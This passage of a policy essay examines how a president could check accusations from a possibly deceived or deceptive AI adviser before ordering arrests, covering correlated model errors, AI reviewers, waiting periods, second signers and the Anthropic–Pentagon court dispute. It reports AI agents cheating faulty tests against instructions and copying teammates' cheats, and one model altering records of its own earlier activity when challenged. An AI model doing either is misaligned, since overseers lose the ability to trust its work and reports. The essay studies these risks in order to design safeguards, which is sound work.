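If the president gets a recording of the general giving treasonous orders, or a call from someone who sounds like her defence minister, she can check it by calling the supposed source on a number she already has. The check is unreliable if the number comes from the message itself or from an AI adviser that looks up numbers for her. A foreign minister who got a voice message from the Marco Rubio impersonator could have exposed the fraud by calling the State Department's switchboard.

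Calling back takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how many impostors it stops at this level of government, but it should work as long as the impostor doesn't control the telephone line. It only establishes who is speaking, so it doesn't help when the real defence minister has read the forged order and sincerely believes there is a plot.

### Whether a second AI can check the first

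Pentagon staff can already ask ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini a question on the same website. Comparing the answers is less useful the more often the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

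Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one unusual case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models sold by different companies may therefore be the same underlying model.

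These models are all old, and some wrong answers may be tempting to anyone. But newer models are more accurate, and in this study more accurate models shared more errors. Shared errors could seriously mislead the president. Suppose a second model is as good as the first at detecting real plots but repeats half of the first model's false alarms. When both flag the general, the chance of a plot is only about 40%, compared with 87% if their errors were independent.

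Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct, and it underrated more accurate models. A weaker model checking a stronger adviser could therefore approve the mistakes they share and reject correct advice.

Models can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those who saw a shared record showing that a teammate had cheated and that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

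An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. The reviewer also had an easier task than the president's, because it could check the code against a clear rule, and there is no such rule for telling a real order from a forged one.

Vaid's results suggest some ways to set up a second opinion:

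- The second model should read the original order and the army's records before it sees the first model's conclusion, or should never see that conclusion at all.
- Each check should start with a fresh copy. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, but when a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents who had seen no cheat.
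- Doubts should go on the record early. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning from an honest agent, 12 did after one warning and two did after two. Once the record had accepted the cheat, however, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Different wording is weak evidence that two reports are independent. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own code. Two AI reports on the general could likewise make the same mistake in different words.

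The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a leader can't pick a reliable checker just by which company made it. All of this research concerns programming, and nobody has tested whether AI agents would copy a false accusation in the same way.

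Forethought recommends buying military AI from several companies and auditing it for secret loyalties. Using several suppliers can help against tampering, since someone who has corrupted one company's model may not have corrupted another's, but it does little against a forged order that goes to every model.

The best check on a forged order is still a person who compares it with genuine ones, as the IAEA's inspectors did with the Niger letters. The check can be quick, but the person has to know what real orders look like and get them from a source the forger hasn't had access to. A record of where each claim came from speeds this up by showing which document to examine. Neither the adviser nor anyone who gains from the arrests should be able to edit that record, because Mythos 5 altered its own earlier activity when someone challenged it.

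| Check | A model's honest mistake | A forged order | A deceptive adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model from the same maker | Catches some | Unlikely to help | May share the same aim |
| Second model from another maker | Catches more | Helps only with genuine orders to compare | Can help if it reads the originals |
| Person who examines the originals | Usually catches it | Good chance, with genuine orders to compare | Good chance, if the adviser doesn't choose the papers |
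| Record of where claims came from | Shows where the mistake entered | Shows that several reports share one origin | Works only if the adviser can't edit it |

### A fixed wait, and what to do during it

Suppose the law forbids arresting a senior officer for plotting until 48 hours after someone has put the accusation in writing. An adviser then gains much less from inventing a deadline, because the president can't order an immediate arrest, whatever she believes. She also doesn't have to argue with a frightened cabinet about whether there is time to check the accusation.

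A real plotter may strike within those 48 hours. A fixed wait is therefore sensible only if the president can protect herself in the meantime with steps that are easy to reverse, such as bringing in palace guards from another command or suspending the general on full pay.

Suspending an accused general can make it worth waiting for a check even when the risk of a coup is higher. Suppose suspending an innocent general for a day does a tenth of the harm of the purge, and that suspension stops four in five of the coups that would otherwise start that day. A one-day check is then worthwhile if a real plotter has less than about a 26% chance of striking first, compared with 9% without suspension.

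But suspension might provoke a coup, as dismissal did in Pakistan. A wiser first step would be one that doesn't single anyone out, such as cancelling all troop movements near the capital for a week. A real plotter may still guess the reason, and no rule can remove that risk.

Delay also helps little unless someone uses it to examine independent evidence. It saved Tukhachevsky in 1930, when Stalin questioned officers whom nobody had accused, but not in 1937, when Stalin mostly read confessions supplied by Yezhov.

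Any law like this will need an exception for emergencies, and manipulators will try to exploit it. The exception should cover as few acts as possible, and it could require approval from someone outside the president's office and lapse after a day or two. A president may need to detain one person immediately, but rarely needs to jail forty officers before anyone has checked the evidence against each of them.

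### Second signatures and a chance to answer

Requiring a second person to approve the arrests helps if that person would notice something the president missed. A minister who signs after reading the same one-page summary as the president adds very little protection. The second signer should see the original order, rely on different staff and lose nothing by refusing. A judge or the leader of a parliamentary committee may be a better choice than a defence minister whom the president can dismiss.

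Consulting more people also makes a leak more likely. If each of three signers has a 2% chance of letting the general know, the chance that at least one will is about 6%. This risk matters if the plot is real, and it is a reason to choose signers from outside the army. The order should also state exactly what it triggers, so that nobody repeats the mistake with the Patriot launchers.

A faction can also gain control of the checkers, as the Sledgehammer trial suggests. Giving checkers long fixed terms and having different bodies appoint them makes this harder, though a patient faction could still fill the posts over several years.

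Second signers tire when they get too many false alarms. The president's adviser raises one about every 20 months, which won't tire anyone. But if an AI system scores the loyalty of 5,000 officers every month and wrongly flags 1% of them, the second signer gets the names of 50 innocent officers a month and will soon approve them without reading. Second signatures should therefore be rare and reserved for acts that are hard to undo. A system that produces 50 names a month shouldn't be able to start an arrest.

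The general himself may have the best explanation. The adviser opposes asking him, arguing that he would strike once he knew he was under suspicion. That objection mostly no longer applies after the president has suspended or detained him, because he already knows. She can ask him about the battalions that same evening, before anyone arrests the other forty. A denial would prove little, but he might name an exercise, a date and an official who approved both, and her staff can check those details without trusting him.

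### What judges do with a claim of urgency

A dispute between Anthropic and the US military shows how courts may treat a leader who says there was no time for a hearing. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth demanded that the company drop those limits within three days. It refused, and on 3 March he formally declared it a supply-chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the company received notice by email on 4 March and the supporting material on 19 March.

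Hegseth had acted under two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the company should have had a hearing first and that the government had shown no urgency to excuse skipping it. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against a critic.

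On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second designation, by two votes to one. The majority held that the military could hear the company after designating it because it needed to move quickly. It also held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because the company had since made its case to Hegseth and lost. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict".

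Nobody in this case forged anything, and losing contracts is very different from losing one's freedom. But the case suggests that judges may defer most when a leader says the danger is immediate, which is what a false warning would lead her to say. Review also took about six months in one court and nearly seven in the other. A hearing will protect the general much better if the law requires it before any long detention than if a judge decides later whether the lack of one mattered.

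### A leader who wants the general gone

The safeguards that give the president better information work only if she wants it. Sensors, sourcing rules, devil's advocates and second opinions from another AI can help a leader who has been deceived, but they can't stop one who is looking for a pretext. She can ignore the clerk's fuel figures, as the Turkish judges ignored the evidence of the typeface. She may even use a reversible step to carry out the purge, by suspending forty-one officers and never holding their hearings.

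Rules that other people control, such as a court order before the arrest, a second signature from someone she can't dismiss, a time limit on suspensions and a vote in the legislature, have a better chance of stopping a leader. Records help if she can't destroy them, because an official who expects an inquiry has a reason to refuse an unlawful order. She can break any of these rules if she has enough soldiers, but the people carrying out her orders can then see that she has broken it.

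That visibility may matter a lot while arrests are still made by people rather than machines. Suppose again that twenty people must cooperate. If a missing signature raises each person's chance of refusing and warning the general from 5% to 10%, the chance that nobody warns him falls from about 36% to about 12%.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues that some would survive because no single person can remove them, and that leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. The second point seems right, especially for a leader who dislikes the general but has planned nothing. A two-day wait and an awkward conversation with a judge might make her drop the idea.

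### Who can change the adviser

An adviser, human or machine, has too much power if it gathers the evidence, judges it, recommends the arrest and controls the president's diary. The simplest limit is to separate these jobs. The system that reads intercepted messages does not need to decide which visitors she sees, and it can report what it found without recommending what to do.

It also matters who can alter the system. A senior official had cited Anthropic's ability to change its models' "guardrails and model weights" (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). In the September ruling, the majority held that this ability could count as a supply-chain risk even if the company's motives were good, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate and deceptive sabotage.

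The two courts also looked at the supplier's power differently. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into a model once the military has installed it. In response to a similar argument, the appeals court said that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using old ones forever. Both points can be true, since a supplier may be unable to alter the AI model the president uses today but still have a great deal of influence over its replacement.

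A government can manage much of that risk without banning a supplier. It can keep the installed version fixed, test each new version on old cases with known answers, and require two people from different offices to approve the change. In Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argues that a government that dislikes a model can simply not buy it. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with the company rather than take longer to examine each use.

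The same precautions should apply to officials inside the government. A supplier has to release a new version to change the adviser, but an aide who writes its instructions may only have to add a sentence telling it to treat contact with a certain general as suspicious. Every change to those instructions should be recorded in a log that the aide can't erase, and someone outside the president's office should read that log.

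Letting fewer outsiders influence the adviser is safer when a leader is being deceived, but when a leader wants a purge, an outsider who can refuse may be one of the last checks. Forethought counts technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a leader can't remove alone. Anthropic's limits were weaker because they existed only in its contracts, and the company couldn't enforce them through the software. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could let the government coerce its suppliers.

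The majority's concern is also legitimate because no army wants a weapon or an adviser that stops working when a company objects to the mission. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November. A legislature could avoid part of the conflict by writing the limits into law. A supplier that refused to help with an unlawful arrest would then be enforcing the country's rules instead of its own, and the president would have to persuade the legislature, rather than one company, to change them.
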